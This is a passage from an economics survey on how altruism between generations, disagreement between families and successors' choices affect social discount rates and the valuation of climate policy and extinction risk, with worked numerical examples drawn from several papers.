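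*Future-biased intergenerational altruism* (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2017) models overlapping generations in which people care about their parents' wellbeing as well as their children's, and finds that impatience then increases with distance into the future instead of falling. Millner drops the assumption that everyone is equally altruistic and finds that the usual derivations of both exponential and quasi-hyperbolic weights fail, although people in his model still agree about the rate for the distant future. The particular rates derived from altruism therefore depend heavily on the model, but it seems safe to say that a constant rate needs special assumptions about families.

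### Counting children twice

In the analysis so far, the present generation decides alone, and later people count only because it cares about them. A planner might also value later people in their own right. In 1989, Douglas Bernheim examined what happens when such a planner adds the wellbeing of altruistic parents to that of their children.

Suppose parents give their children's welfare a weight of 0.5, and a planner gives it a weight of 0.8 relative to the parents' welfare. One more unit of welfare for the children adds 0.8 to the planner's total directly and another 0.5 by making the parents happier. That makes it worth 1.3, compared with 1 for a unit that goes to the parents. Because the planner counts the children's welfare twice, the planner discounts it less than the parents do.

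If the same planner adds up all later generations in this way, the weights on their consumption are 1, 1.3, 1.29, 1.16 and so on, eventually falling by a fifth per generation. V is then 300 years of consumption, compared with 150 if each generation's consumption counts only once.

Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning used the same reasoning in 2007, but chose the planner's weights so that the final discount rate is constant. If parents give the next generation's wellbeing a weight of 0.5, a planner who gives later generations' wellbeing separate weights of 0.4, 0.36, 0.324 and so on discounts consumption by a factor of 0.9 per generation. In the running example, these parents would decline the cut in extinction risk, but the planner would accept it. Farhi and Werning were interested in inequality. In their model, inequality between families grows without limit under efficient policy if the planner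 counts only the first generation, and giving later generations separate weight prevents this.

Counting twice can also remove the bias towards the present. Galperti and Strulovici consider people with quasi-hyperbolic weights, such as 1, 0.4, 0.32. A planner who adds up the wellbeing of successive generations with weights of 1, 0.4, 0.16 gives their consumption weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64. The planner therefore discounts consumption at a constant rate of about 0.7% a year, although every generation discounts its children at 3.1%.

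Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke extended the argument in 2018 to people who disagree about discounting. Their planner discounts at a constant rate, agrees with any preference that all people in all generations share, and takes everyone into account. They proved that over a long enough horizon, such a planner must almost always discount less than the most patient individual does in the long run. Averaging the weights that people alive today place on the future, as Brody and Hughston do, only lowers the long-run rate to that of the most patient person.

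Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, attributes to Ronald Dworkin, Paul Milgrom and Itai Sher the view that the double counting is an error. On this view, if parents want their children to do well because it is morally good, the planner has already counted that good in the children's own welfare and should not add it again. Otherwise an orphan's welfare would count for less than that of a child with many doting relatives. Debraj Ray replies that parents, as well as holding a moral opinion, feel joy when their children are happy and pain when they suffer, and that a planner who counts joy and pain has no reason to leave these out.

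Eden argues that the dispute matters little, because both calculations above leave out the dead. Today's parents also had parents who cared about them. A planner who treats that previous generation consistently gives its wellbeing a weight of 1.25 (1/0.8), and it gave its children a weight of 0.5. This adds 0.625 to the value of a unit for today's parents, bringing it to 1.625. A unit for their children is still worth 1.3, which is 0.8 of 1.625, so the altruism cancels out and leaves only the planner's own weight of 0.8.

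She proves that this holds whenever the population grows at a constant rate and the planner gives later generations enough weight. Real population growth changes slowly, and she finds that altruism still has a negligible effect on the social ranking, even under extreme assumptions about how much people care.

Whether the dead should count is less clear. Eden thinks counting them is unavoidable if the planner aims to satisfy people's preferences, since people have preferences about what happens after they die. If only experiences matter, nothing done today can help the dead. Eden responds to this objection that a planner who could have made a binding promise to them would have taken their hopes into account, and would now be keeping the promise. This argument may not persuade a planner who made no such promise.

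Eden's result concerns how to divide consumption among a population of a given size, whereas extinction determines whether that population exists. It therefore does not follow from the result that living parents' distress at the prospect of having no descendants should also cancel out.

### Other people's children

Double counting gives later generations more weight than the living give them. Nesje (2022), in *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism*, finds a reason for a lower discount rate that relies only on the preferences of the living. People may care about the next generation as a whole, but their savings go to their own children.

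In an example with two families, each parent gives a weight of 0.4 to the wellbeing of their own children and 0.2 to that of the other family's children. A parent cares about their own grandchildren through both sets of children, so the grandchildren's weight is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2.

| Generation | Weight on own family | Weight on other family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
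| Grandchildren | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Great-grandchildren | 0.112 | 0.104 | 0.216 |

The totals decline exponentially, with each generation's total 0.6 times the previous one, which is a discount rate of 1.7% a year. The weights on a parent's own family fall by 60% at first and by a smaller percentage after that, so their decline is not exponential.

When a parent saves for her children, parents in other families are pleased too, but she doesn't take this into account when deciding how much to save. In Nesje's model with two families, each passes on about 47% of its wealth, although both would prefer that everyone passed on 60%. With many families, each parent cares very little about any particular stranger's child, and the share falls to 40%. An economist who inferred the discount rate from saving would then get 3.1% a year, instead of the 1.7% implied by the share they prefer. Everyone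 would agree to save more if the others did too, but nobody would do so alone. Amartya Sen described a two-period version of this problem in 1961 and called it the isolation paradox.

This is a problem for the practice of setting δ to match market returns, as Nordhaus did. At his 1.5% a year, a generation 30 years away has a weight of about 0.64. Nesje calculates that if care for other families' children adds 10% to the care revealed by saving, the rate falls to 1.2%, and if it adds 20%, the rate falls to 0.9%. Welfare a century away then counts for 34% or 81% more. In the running example, V rises from 67 years to 83 or 111, and the planner accepts the offer only at the 0.9% rate.

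The argument fails if people care about other families mainly in the present. If parents value other families' wellbeing today, and value those families' children only because the families themselves do, they make the same trade-off between present and future for strangers as for themselves. The discount rate inferred from their saving is then the right one. Nesje thinks such preferences unlikely, since experiments show that people favour their own group among their contemporaries. His model also rules out gifts to other people's children, and he leaves open whether public spending on the next generation would lead parents to save less for their own children.

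People in surveys and experiments do show concern for future people outside their families. *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, by Law, Amormino and colleagues, reports a preregistered study of 5,801 people in which judgments about future people followed social distance more closely than distance in time. This supports deriving discount weights from relationships, as all these models do. It does not establish whether the adjustment to Nordhaus's rate should be 10%, 20% or something else, nor can savings data.

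## Overlapping generations: own impatience and care for the unborn

Most people save mainly for their own old age, so their savings are weak evidence of how much they care about later generations. A worker who pays into a pension moves consumption from her youth to her retirement, whereas paying for a flood barrier that will protect a city in 2200 moves it to people who don't exist yet. The infinitely lived planner applies a single δ to both decisions, but a person can be impatient about her own later years and still care a great deal about the unborn, or be patient about her own future and care little about them.

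### Two rates instead of one

*Equilibrium resource management with altruistic overlapping generations* (Ekeland, Karp and Sumaila, 2014) separates people's own impatience from their care for the unborn in a model of a fishery. As in Blanchard's model, everyone has a constant yearly chance of dying, m, so people discount their own future welfare at δ + m. They discount the welfare of people not yet born at a different rate, λ, and a low λ means they care a lot about them. In the simplest case, births equal deaths, so the population stays constant.

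The weight that a living person gives to welfare in year t has two parts. Her own welfare in that year has a weight of e^(−(δ+m)t). The rest belongs to people born between now and then, who arrive at a rate of m per head of population. Someone born in year s will discount her own welfare in year t by e^(−(δ+m)(t−s)), and the living person discounts the result from year s back to today by e^(−λs). Adding up all the years of birth gives

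d(t) = e^(−(δ+m)t) + m ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λs) e^(−(δ+m)(t−s)) ds

and solving the integral gives

d(t) = [m e^(−λt) + (δ − λ) e^(−(δ+m)t)] / (δ + m − λ)

(If λ happens to equal δ + m, the formula becomes e^(−(δ+m)t)(1 + mt).)

The table uses illustrative values of 2% for δ, 2% for m and 0.5% for λ. At this value of m, people live another 50 years on average.

| Years from now | Weight on own welfare | Weight on the unborn | Total weight | Discount rate at that date |
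|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 0.368 | 0.294 | 0.662 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.135 | 0.368 | 0.503 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.336 | 0.354 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.5% |

The discount rate starts at δ, not δ + m, because at first each person who dies is replaced by a newborn whose welfare counts almost in full. It then falls towards λ. The weight on the unborn rises for about half a century, as more of them are born, before discounting at λ reduces it. If people care less about the unborn than about their own later years, the rate rises instead, for example from 2% to 3% when λ is 3%. The rate is constant only when λ equals δ, and only then does the single planner accurately represent what living people want.

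Ekeland and colleagues assume paternalistic altruism, but with a constant population, non-paternalistic altruism gives the same kind of formula with a different λ. Population growth matters more. When people have to share a good, growth leaves the starting rate at δ and the long-run rate at λ. For a public good such as safety from extinction, which each person enjoys in full however many others do, both rates fall by the rate of population growth.

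For an extinction that might happen now, V is the sum of all the weights:

V = 1/(δ + m) + m / (λ(δ + m))

The first term is what people would lose themselves, and the second is what they would lose through their care for the unborn. With the values in the table, these are 25 and 100 years of consumption, so V is 125 years. That is enough for people to accept the offer in the running example. People who care only about themselves decline it, and so does a single planner with a δ of 2%, for whom V is 50 years. The people in the table are just as impatient about their own lives as that planner, but they would accept at any λ below about 0.67%. Their plans are time-inconsistent, though, because their discount rate falls with distance into the future.

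### How a selfish economy can look like one planner

If one rate can't describe both motives, an economist who infers δ from interest rates needs to know which motive those rates reflect. In *Trading off generations*, Schneider, Traeger and Winkler (2012) take the extreme case in which nobody saves for anyone else. Their households start work with no assets, live for a fixed number of years from then on, save while they are young and spend everything before they die. Once growth is steady, total consumption and capital follow the same path as in an economy run by an infinitely lived planner with suitably chosen preferences.

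The planner who fits has a different δ from the households, however. Each household chooses its consumption so that

r = δ(household) + η × growth of consumption over its own life

and the planner chooses so that

r = δ(planner) + η × growth of average consumption

If both have the same η and face the same interest rate, subtracting one equation from the other gives

δ(planner) = δ(household) + η × (growth over a life − growth of the average)

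In this economy, people's consumption grows faster over their own lives than average consumption does, because old people, who consume the most, keep dying and being replaced by young people, who consume the least. The planner never dies, so the planner's equation includes only the slower growth of the average, and a higher δ has to make up the difference. Population growth widens the gap, because the planner gives more weight to larger generations and households don't.

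Schneider and colleagues calculate the gap for an interest rate of 5.5%, growth of 2%, a constant population and lives of 50 years.

| η | δ of the planner who fits the market | δ of the households |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | −5.3% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.67 | 4.2% | 1.9% |

The planner's 3.5% follows from the Ramsey rule. The top row uses η and δ from Nordhaus's model of the time. A market with that interest rate would require households that prefer later pleasures to earlier ones, which Schneider and colleagues regard as a reason to doubt that η is 2. In the middle row, households have the same δ that Stern chose for his planner on ethical grounds, yet an economist who fitted a planner to their market would report 3.5%.

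The exact figures may be unreliable because, in all three rows, a household's consumption grows by about 5.4% a year and so rises nearly fifteenfold over its life. Real people's consumption rises far less. The direction of the gap is more certain, since with equal values of η it holds whenever households in such an economy save anything overall.

The larger problem is that the interest rate in this economy does not reflect how much people care about the unborn. Two countries with the same technology, lifespans and private impatience will have the same interest rate if nobody in either leaves money to heirs out of altruism, even if the citizens of one would vote to spend heavily on protecting the 23rd century and the citizens of the other would not. Schneider and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that the altruistic motive for bequests is weak in practice, and that the pleasure of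 giving better explains much of what people do leave. Nesje objected to setting δ from market returns because saving does not reflect care for other people's children, and in this economy it does not reflect care for people's own children either.

Nordhaus stresses that interest rates can still show whether other investments would help later people more cheaply than emission cuts, but they can't show how much help to give. Schneider and colleagues suggest looking outside the market for that, for example at votes on long-term public investments. Failing that, they would set the planner's rate equal to the households' own δ, because a person's consumption at any given date would then not depend on when they were born.

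A planner who sets a lower rate, as Stern does, faces a conflict between treating generations equally and treating the young and old of the same year equally. A model with one immortal agent cannot show this conflict. Suppose the planner discounts later generations at 0.1%, households discount their own later years at 2%, and η is 1. At any date, the planner would then give people at the end of a 50-year life only 39% as much consumption as people at the beginning. This is because the planner discounts each person's lifetime welfare at 0.1% up to birth and at the person's own 2% after that, so an old person's welfare today has been discounted at the higher rate for more years. Schneider and colleagues also prove that a government which can only tax wages and capital income, at the same rates for all ages, cannot in general reach this planner's optimum.

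### A slow danger and people who care only for themselves

Selfishness makes the most difference when the danger is distant. If humanity were going to die out in exactly 100 years unless somebody acted, preventing this would be worth almost 70 years of present consumption to someone in the first table with a λ of 0.5%. It would be worth about five and a half months' consumption to someone with no concern for the unborn, who would have only a small chance of still being alive. If extinction were imminent, preventing it would be worth 125 years to the first person and 25 to the second. Moving the danger a century away therefore raises the ratio between their valuations from 5 to about 150.

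In 1998 Richard Howarth simulated a climate economy of overlapping generations and compared it with an early version of Nordhaus's DICE model. Schneider and colleagues report that his results resembled those of DICE when he left the generations to the market, but differed substantially when a planner added up the welfare of all generations. The resemblance is a problem for using DICE as a guide to what society owes later generations, because an economy of people saving for their own retirement produces much the same path. In 2000 Howarth found that adjusting time preference could also make the two kinds of planner produce similar results, which fits the later theorems.

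Reyer Gerlagh and Bob van der Zwaan traced differences between overlapping-generations models and models with a single, infinitely lived planner to ageing and to policies that redistribute between generations. People who expect a longer retirement save more, which lowers interest rates and raises the present value of later damage, even if nobody cares more about the unborn. This cannot happen in the single-planner models, because the planner never retires.

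*Reversible Environmental Catastrophes with Disconnected Generations* (Heijdra and Heijnen, 2020) adds a tipping point. People live for two periods, enjoy the environment when they are old, and clean up a little because it gives them a warm glow. Random shocks sometimes push the environment into a heavily polluted state, where it can remain for a very long time. People clean up more when this happens, but not enough to restore the environment, which recovers only after favorable shocks. A planner who takes later generations into account eliminates the polluted state. A government that follows a simple rule, spending more on cleanup the worse the environment gets, makes such catastrophes much rarer.

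### Asset prices that bring later damage forward

Even selfish people may have a reason to act if they own something that will outlast them. Suppose a factory earns $100 a year forever and the interest rate is 4%, so that it sells for $2,500. If buyers learn that warming will cut its earnings by a fifth from the fiftieth year on, the price falls by $68 today. An owner who plans to sell next year will never see the damage, but she loses the $68 all the same and would support a policy that prevented the loss for less. The buyer may not live to see the damage either. He pays less because he will also have to sell one day. (The figures are illustrative.)

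Karp and Rezai (2012), in *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy with Overlapping Generations*, build a model around this mechanism. People live for two 35-year periods and care only about themselves. The old own all the capital, which never wears out, and sell it to the young. Workers can also use a natural resource that nobody owns, such as a fishery or a forest, and they overuse it. In the numerical version, the resource shrinks to 28.5% of its natural maximum when there is no policy.

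A tax on using the resource at first lowers both wages and the earnings of capital, so total real income falls. Capital earns more in real terms as the resource recovers, and its price rises immediately because it reflects those future earnings. In the model, this gain to the old, who own the capital, outweighs their loss of current earnings. The young do not gain from the higher price, because they pay exactly what the capital will be worth to them. Their wages reflect only what labour produces today, so they are worse off over their whole lives unless the resource was already recovering without the tax.

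The old can still win the young's support by giving them a larger share of the tax revenue than later young people will get. A small tax then benefits both living generations, although neither cares about the unborn, and also benefits generations far enough in the future. On this account, the main conflict over environmental policy is between today's old and young.

Asset prices respond in this way only if two conditions hold. First, capital must last long enough for the old to have something to sell. If it wears out at 2% a year, about half is left after 35 years, and at 6% only a ninth. Second, each additional unit of new capital must take more consumption to produce than the last. In DICE, one unit of consumption always becomes one unit of capital, which fixes the price of capital and rules the effect out. Karp and Rezai's own model goes to the other extreme, where capital never wears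 out and no new capital is made.

The result is weaker in a later paper, *Asset prices and incentives for climate policy* (Karp, Peri and Rezai, 2021), which uses a model calibrated to DICE in which capital wears out and people can build more of it at a rising cost. Cutting emissions lowers the price of capital by leaving people less income to buy assets with, but raises it by making capital more productive later, in a better climate. With η close to zero, the first cuts raise the price and help both generations. At the more usual η of 2, climate policy lowers the price, so owners lose, and selfish people adopt substantial policies only if the young have a lot of influence.

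Karp, Peri and Rezai (2024) conclude in the published version of *Selfish Incentives for Climate Policy* that changing asset prices have only a small effect on emissions, and that the young generation's concern for its own later consumption has a much larger one. Peri also told the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) that the effect on asset owners' wealth is real but small. It therefore seems unwise to rely on asset owners to protect the distant future out of self-interest.

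### Debt that later generations repay

Public debt can do more, because the government decides how large the transfer is. It taxes carbon and borrows to compensate the people who lose from the tax. Later generations repay the debt out of what they gain from reduced climate damage. The people who buy the bonds would otherwise have invested their savings in factories and machines, so later generations inherit fewer machines but a better climate.

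Whether everybody gains depends on the interest rate. Suppose emission cuts cost $100 today and the government borrows the money at 3%, compounded continuously. After 50 years it owes $448. If the cuts prevent $600 of damage in that year, later people can repay the debt and keep $152. If they prevent only $400, later people lose. Neither δ nor λ enters the calculation, so people who disagree about what they owe the unborn could agree on the policy.

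Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues (2021), in *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win*, calculate how large such gains could be. Their model has 55 overlapping generations, a changing population and technical progress. Coal, oil and gas become more expensive to extract, and a clean alternative is available. The climate and damage equations come from Nordhaus. They look for the carbon tax that gives every present and future generation the same percentage gain, and make that gain as large as possible. Because they don't maximise a weighted sum of welfare, they don't have to choose a social discount rate. With damage at the high end of estimates, the best tax starts at $70 and rises by 1.5% a year, and every generation gains almost 5%.

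The transfers behind this result are large. In a version summarised by Karp and colleagues, the tax starts at $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide and everyone gains 0.73%. The government compensates present generations with 1.2% of their consumption and taxes future generations at 8% of their lifetime consumption. Later people are better off than without the policy, but they would be better off still if they refused to pay. The scheme works only if governments honour such debts for generations and the living don't undo the transfers by leaving larger bequests, as the parents in Barro's dynasty would.

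*Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues) uses a version of the model with several world regions. It shows that exactly equal gains would put exceptionally heavy burdens on future generations in some regions. If no generation in any region has to give up more than 10% of its consumption, everyone can still gain at least 4%. But a carbon tax does far too little for the climate unless all the major emitters, especially China, adopt it immediately.

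Debt may also help governments win voters' support for a carbon price. Rezai and van der Ploeg (2026), in *The Politics of Carbon Pricing*, find that it can secure a majority, more easily in countries that are net lenders to the rest of the world. Carbon pricing lowers wages, and governments that also cut taxes on labour need to borrow less.

### When nobody is left to repay or to buy

Both mechanisms rely on people who will be alive whether or not the present generation acts, and who will be richer if it does. Extinction removes these people. (None of the models above includes extinction, so the following argument extends them.)

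Suppose a government borrows to reduce a one-time chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99%, as in the running example. In 99% of cases, humanity would have survived anyway, and later generations repay the debt although the effort has made them no richer. In 0.99% of cases, humanity dies out despite the effort, and nobody repays anything. In the remaining 0.01%, the effort saves humanity, and those who repay the debt would otherwise never have existed.

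The government could probably still borrow, since lenders expect repayment if they survive and have no use for money if they don't. But the debt no longer benefits every generation. Later generations either pay for something that made no difference to them or exist only because of it, and we can call existence a gain only after deciding how to count lives that might never have begun. Climate damage requires no such decision, because later generations gain the $152 left over after repayment.

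When the danger is near, asset prices fail for a simpler reason. If humanity survives, the owner's factory sells for $2,500 whether or not she helped to reduce the risk. If it doesn't, neither she nor any buyer will be alive. Her effort increases her chance of living to sell the factory, but the value she places on her own life already includes that benefit.

A distant extinction that everybody expects would affect prices today. In the 2021 model by Karp and colleagues, capital is worth nothing in the final period because no generation follows to buy it, and each earlier buyer would take this into account. If the world were certain to end in 50 years, the factory would sell for about $2,160, or $340 less than if there were no risk of extinction. A constant extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, added to the 4% interest rate, would lower the price by about $60, and permanently cutting that hazard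 by a tenth would restore only $6, or a quarter of 1%. The price reflects the profits that extinction would end but not the lives, whereas a planner with a δ of 0.1% would give up 5% of consumption every year for the same cut.

Selfish people still value their own survival. For the people in the first table, survival is worth 25 years of consumption, too little for them to accept the offer in the running example. If a year of life is worth four years' consumption, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, survival is worth 100 years of consumption, and the offer exactly breaks even. In this model, the value of survival is the same at every age because everyone faces the same risk of death, but in reality the young have more years to lose.

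## Successors who make their own choices

The present generation can decide how much it gives up, but it cannot bind later generations. A planner who calculates the best level of present effort assumes that later generations will carry out the rest of the plan. If they will not, the present generation does better to base its effort on what it expects them to do, which may mean making more effort or less.

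### Expecting neglect

Suppose a generation cares directly about both its children and its grandchildren, giving the children's welfare a weight of 0.4 and the grandchildren's a weight of 0.36. The children will in turn give their own children's welfare a weight of 0.4. A danger will reduce the grandchildren's welfare by 100 units unless somebody prevents it.

In one version, prevention takes a sea wall. The first generation can build it at a cost of 10, but it works only if the second generation spends 50 on upkeep. In the other version, a single repair removes the danger, and it costs 30 if the first generation makes it or 50 if the second does. The table gives the net value of each choice to the first generation. (The figures are illustrative.)

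| Choice of the first generation | If the second would pay 50 | If the second would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | +6 | −10 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Make the repair now | +6 | +6 |
| Leave the repair for later | +16 | 0 |

The second generation will refuse to spend the 50 units in both versions, because it values saving its children 100 units at only 40. The first generation would like it to spend them, since both amounts are further away for the first generation, which values the 50 at 20 and the 100 at 36. Because it knows the second generation will refuse, the first generation gives up on the wall but makes the repair itself. Expected neglect lowers present effort when that effort is useless without later help, and raises it when present effort replaces later effort.

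Economists usually analyse such situations by looking for a Markov equilibrium. Each generation uses a rule to choose what to do based on the conditions it inherits, such as the amount of carbon in the air. In equilibrium, each rule is best for the generation using it, given the rules that later generations will use. The past affects choices only through the inherited conditions, so generations don't keep their ancestors' promises or punish them for neglect.

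Handing over control does not by itself cause a conflict. Haurie (2005), in *A Multigenerational Game Model to Analyze Sustainable Development*, lets each generation run the economy for a random length of time and weights later generations exponentially, as in Barro's dynasty. The equilibrium is then the plan a single planner would choose. If the yearly chance of a handover is 2% and each generation counts for 0.9 of the one before, that planner discounts at 0.2% a year. Successors depart from the plan only when they rank the later future differently, as the second generation does in the table.

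### The carbon price when successors save too little

In *Consistent climate policies* (2018), Reyer Gerlagh and Matti Liski apply this reasoning to a climate economy in which each generation discounts the future with quasi-hyperbolic weights, βφᵗ. Every generation wants its successors to save more than they will. Capital is a poor way to help the distant future because the generations in between consume too much of it. The benefits of emissions cuts are harder for them to consume, since they arrive after decades and last for centuries. Gerlagh and Liski find that the equilibrium carbon price is several times the price given by discounting the damage at the return on capital.

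A simplified model of this kind shows how the gap arises. (The derivation is an illustration and not taken from their paper.) Let welfare be the logarithm of consumption, let capital earn a share θ of output and wear out within a generation, and let each tonne of carbon destroy a fixed share of later output. Each generation then saves a constant share of output, and the return on capital implies a discount factor per generation of

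ψ = βφ / (1 − θφ(1 − β))

With β = ½, φ = 0.8 and θ = 0.3, ψ is 0.45. Each generation saves 14% of output, although its ancestors would have wanted it to save 24%. Discounting at the market return gives damage t generations away a weight of ψᵗ, while the present generation's equilibrium choice gives it ψφᵗ⁻¹. The second weight is (φ/ψ)ᵗ⁻¹ times the first, which is 1 for damage to the next generation and about 5.5 for damage four generations away. A government that applied the market rate to distant damage would do too little about it, even by the standards of the impatient people it represents.

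The result depends on the assumption that successors will not emit more because they inherit a cleaner atmosphere. In the simplified model, the carbon price is a fixed share of output, however much atmospheric carbon people inherit. If each further tonne does more harm than the last, successors who inherit less carbon have less reason to cut emissions, and their additional emissions offset some of the earlier cuts.

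### Altruistic tribes

Disagreement among people alive at the same time may be a larger obstacle than disagreement between generations. In *Provision of a Public Good with Altruistic Overlapping Generations and Many Tribes*, Karp (2012) divides the world into equal tribes of overlapping generations who care about their own tribe's descendants. All tribes share the same atmosphere, but each pays for its own emission cuts. As in the fishery model, people discount their own later welfare at δ + m and the welfare of the unborn at λ.

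Karp sets δ and m at 2% each. Without policy, atmospheric carbon dioxide reaches 700 parts per million in 2100. The table shows the percentage by which each combination of altruism and unity lowers that level when doubling carbon from its pre-industrial level costs three times as much as halving emissions.

| Care for the unborn | One tribe | Five tribes | Ten tribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 33% | 12% | 8% |
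| λ = 2% | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| λ = 10% | 19% | 5% | 2% |
| None | 17% | 4% | 2% |

In the model, a united world with no altruism toward future generations reduces carbon emissions more than a world of five tribes with the maximum altruism the model allows. Each of the five tribes counts only the fifth of the harm from its emissions that falls on the tribe itself, and its altruism applies only to that fifth. With ten tribes, greater altruism increases the reduction by at most six percentage points.

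These figures come from an equilibrium in which every tribe cuts emissions more when there is more carbon in the air. If one tribe makes extra cuts today, every tribe cuts less later, much as the repair in the three-generation example replaces a later one. The same model has other equilibria in which tribes make their largest cuts while carbon is still low, so extra cuts today encourage more cuts later. With five tribes and λ close to zero, carbon settles at 760 parts per million in the first kind of equilibrium but can stop at 463 in one of the others. The level that gives the highest constant welfare is 402.

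In these better equilibria, altruism can matter more than unity, especially when there are many tribes. The kind of equilibrium people would settle on depends on what they expect of each other, and Karp knows of no convincing argument for expecting one kind rather than another. He concludes that climate negotiations are worthwhile even if nobody can enforce the outcome, because they help governments coordinate on a better equilibrium. However, his model is too simple to be used for recommending actual policies. It has no private investment, technical progress or catastrophe.

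### How altruism can make everyone's future worse

In Karp's table, more care for descendants always helps a little. *Destructive intergenerational altruism* (Asheim and Nesje, 2015) describes an economy in which more care does harm, because people express it through investments that damage a shared atmosphere.

The economy consists of a great many small dynasties like Barro's, with a weight of a on the next generation. If capital has no side effects, dynasties keep saving until

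a(1 + return on capital) = 1

The return falls as capital accumulates, so parents with a higher value of *a* save for longer. Their descendants end up richer, and the outcome satisfies several standard tests of fairness between generations.

Now suppose there are two kinds of capital, brown and green. Brown capital is more productive, but the world's total stock of it lowers everyone's welfare by the same proportion. One family's savings hardly affect that total, so each family chooses brown capital, which gives its own children a better start whatever other families do. The more parents care, the more brown capital they accumulate. Production cannot grow beyond a certain limit, but the harm keeps growing, so long-run welfare falls towards zero as a approaches 1.

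A numerical version shows the turning point. (The functions are illustrative. Output from k units of brown capital is 8k/(k + 2), welfare is the square root of consumption, the harm multiplies it by e^(−k/10), and green capital is 10% less productive.)

| Weight a on the next generation | Brown capital | Welfare before the harm | Welfare after the harm | Welfare if brown capital is banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
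| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.95 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2.45 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.58 | 0.95 | 2.57 |
| 0.99 | 38 | 2.76 | 0.06 | 2.75 |

Some altruism is useful because families who care very little about their descendants leave them poor. When the weight on altruism rises above about a half, the shared harm grows faster than the private gain.

The remedy is a ban on brown capital, or a tax high enough to have the same effect. Families then save in green capital, and greater care for children improves the future again. A complete ban can be too strict if brown capital is much more productive or does little damage, as in the first row.

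Asheim and Nesje point out that if parents care equally about all families' descendants, a single family has no reason to save at all, because it can't noticeably affect the average wellbeing of the next generation. Families also can't rely on green capital becoming cheaper with experience. If everyone shares the knowledge gained, no family has a reason to pay for the early, expensive stage.

The result is extreme because it assumes that each dynasty is negligibly small, whereas a large country would bear a noticeable part of the harm it causes. But the argument applies to any advice to lower δ that does not also change what people may do to benefit their children. A lower discount rate encourages all long-lived investments, including those that make a catastrophe more likely.

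### The generation at the brink

A treaty among all governments would stop countries from harming one another, but unborn people cannot take part in the negotiations. In *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, Maggi and Staiger (2022) ask how much such a treaty could achieve if every country joined and complied. In their basic model, each generation cares only about itself. Its emissions raise its consumption but add to a stock of carbon. Welfare falls gradually as the stock grows, until the stock reaches a threshold beyond which life becomes nearly impossible.

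Far from the threshold, a country emits until the benefit of another tonne equals the damage that tonne does to the country itself in the present generation. A planner would multiply this damage by

N / (1 − φq)

where N is the number of countries, φ the planner's weight on the next generation and q the share of carbon that remains in the air a generation later. With ten countries, a φ of 0.8 and a q of 0.9, the planner counts the damage about 36 times. A treaty corrects the factor of ten, but the remaining factor of 3.6 concerns people who are not at the table. (The numbers are illustrative, although a q of 0.9 matches an estimate that Maggi and Staiger cite.)

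If all countries share one threshold, carbon accumulates until some generation reaches the brink. That generation would suffer the collapse itself, so even without a treaty it cuts emissions to the level that keeps the stock constant. Humanity survives, but consumption drops sharply and every later generation has to live at the brink. A treaty slows the approach to the brink and may prevent the world from reaching it. For a range of thresholds, though, the world still reaches the brink under a treaty, where a planner who gave direct weight to later generations would have stopped short.

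The last-minute rescue can fail if some countries are more vulnerable than others. The first country to reach its threshold can't stop global warming alone, and the others will help only if its refugees would cost them more than cutting emissions. Countries may collapse one after another even when their thresholds differ only slightly. At least as many countries survive with a treaty as without one. A planner who cares more about later generations sometimes saves fewer countries than one who cares less, because the cost of a collapse falls mainly on people alive at the time, and their successors no longer have to stay below that country's threshold.

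Adding altruism leaves these conclusions broadly intact but creates a new way to free-ride. Suppose there are two countries and everyone expects the next generation to reach the brink. An extra tonne emitted today will not make the climate worse for that generation, because the next generation will stop at the same stock of carbon either way. To do so, it will have to emit about 0.9 tonnes less, and the other country's citizens will make half of that cut. Parents who care about their own children therefore have less reason to hold back, and may emit more than they would if there were no brink. Earlier generations can foresee this, and may cut emissions to keep the world out of this situation.

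The rescue also depends on knowing exactly where the threshold lies. Maggi and Staiger cite a 2013 paper by Scott Barrett, who found that uncertainty about the threshold can lead countries acting separately into catastrophe. A treaty can then reduce the risk, but it must be enforced. The thresholds for most real catastrophes are unknown, so it would be rash to count on a generation that stops just in time.

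### Trying out a dangerous technology

Too little concern for successors does not always lead to too much risk. Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, considers technologies whose safety people learn about by using them, such as artificial intelligence and risky biological research. Each generation lives for two periods and decides when young whether to use the technology. Using it gives the young a guaranteed benefit s. If the technology is dangerous, each use has a chance h of causing a catastrophe that reduces the welfare of everyone alive, young and old, by one unit.

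Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that h, the chance that a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe each time it is used, is 20%. After one use without a catastrophe, they lower the probability that it is dangerous to 44%, and after ten such uses to about 10%. If a catastrophe occurs, they know the technology is dangerous and everyone stops using it.

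Pitsuwan finds many equilibria, each with a limit on the probability of danger up to which generations are willing to use the technology. The table compares the range of these limits with a planner's limit, for s = 0.1 and h = 0.2. (The parameter values are illustrative.)

| Weight on the next period | Limits in equilibrium | Planner's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% to 56% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 44% to 61% | 48% |
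| 0.98 | 44% to 62% | 78% |

A young generation that thought only of the current period would accept a probability of up to 50%, the point at which its expected loss equals its benefit. The young are more willing to take the risk if their successors will use the technology anyway, since they may as well take the benefit first. But they are also more cautious because, if they use the technology safely, their successors will become more confident and use it too. The young will then be exposed to those experiments in old age without sharing the benefits.

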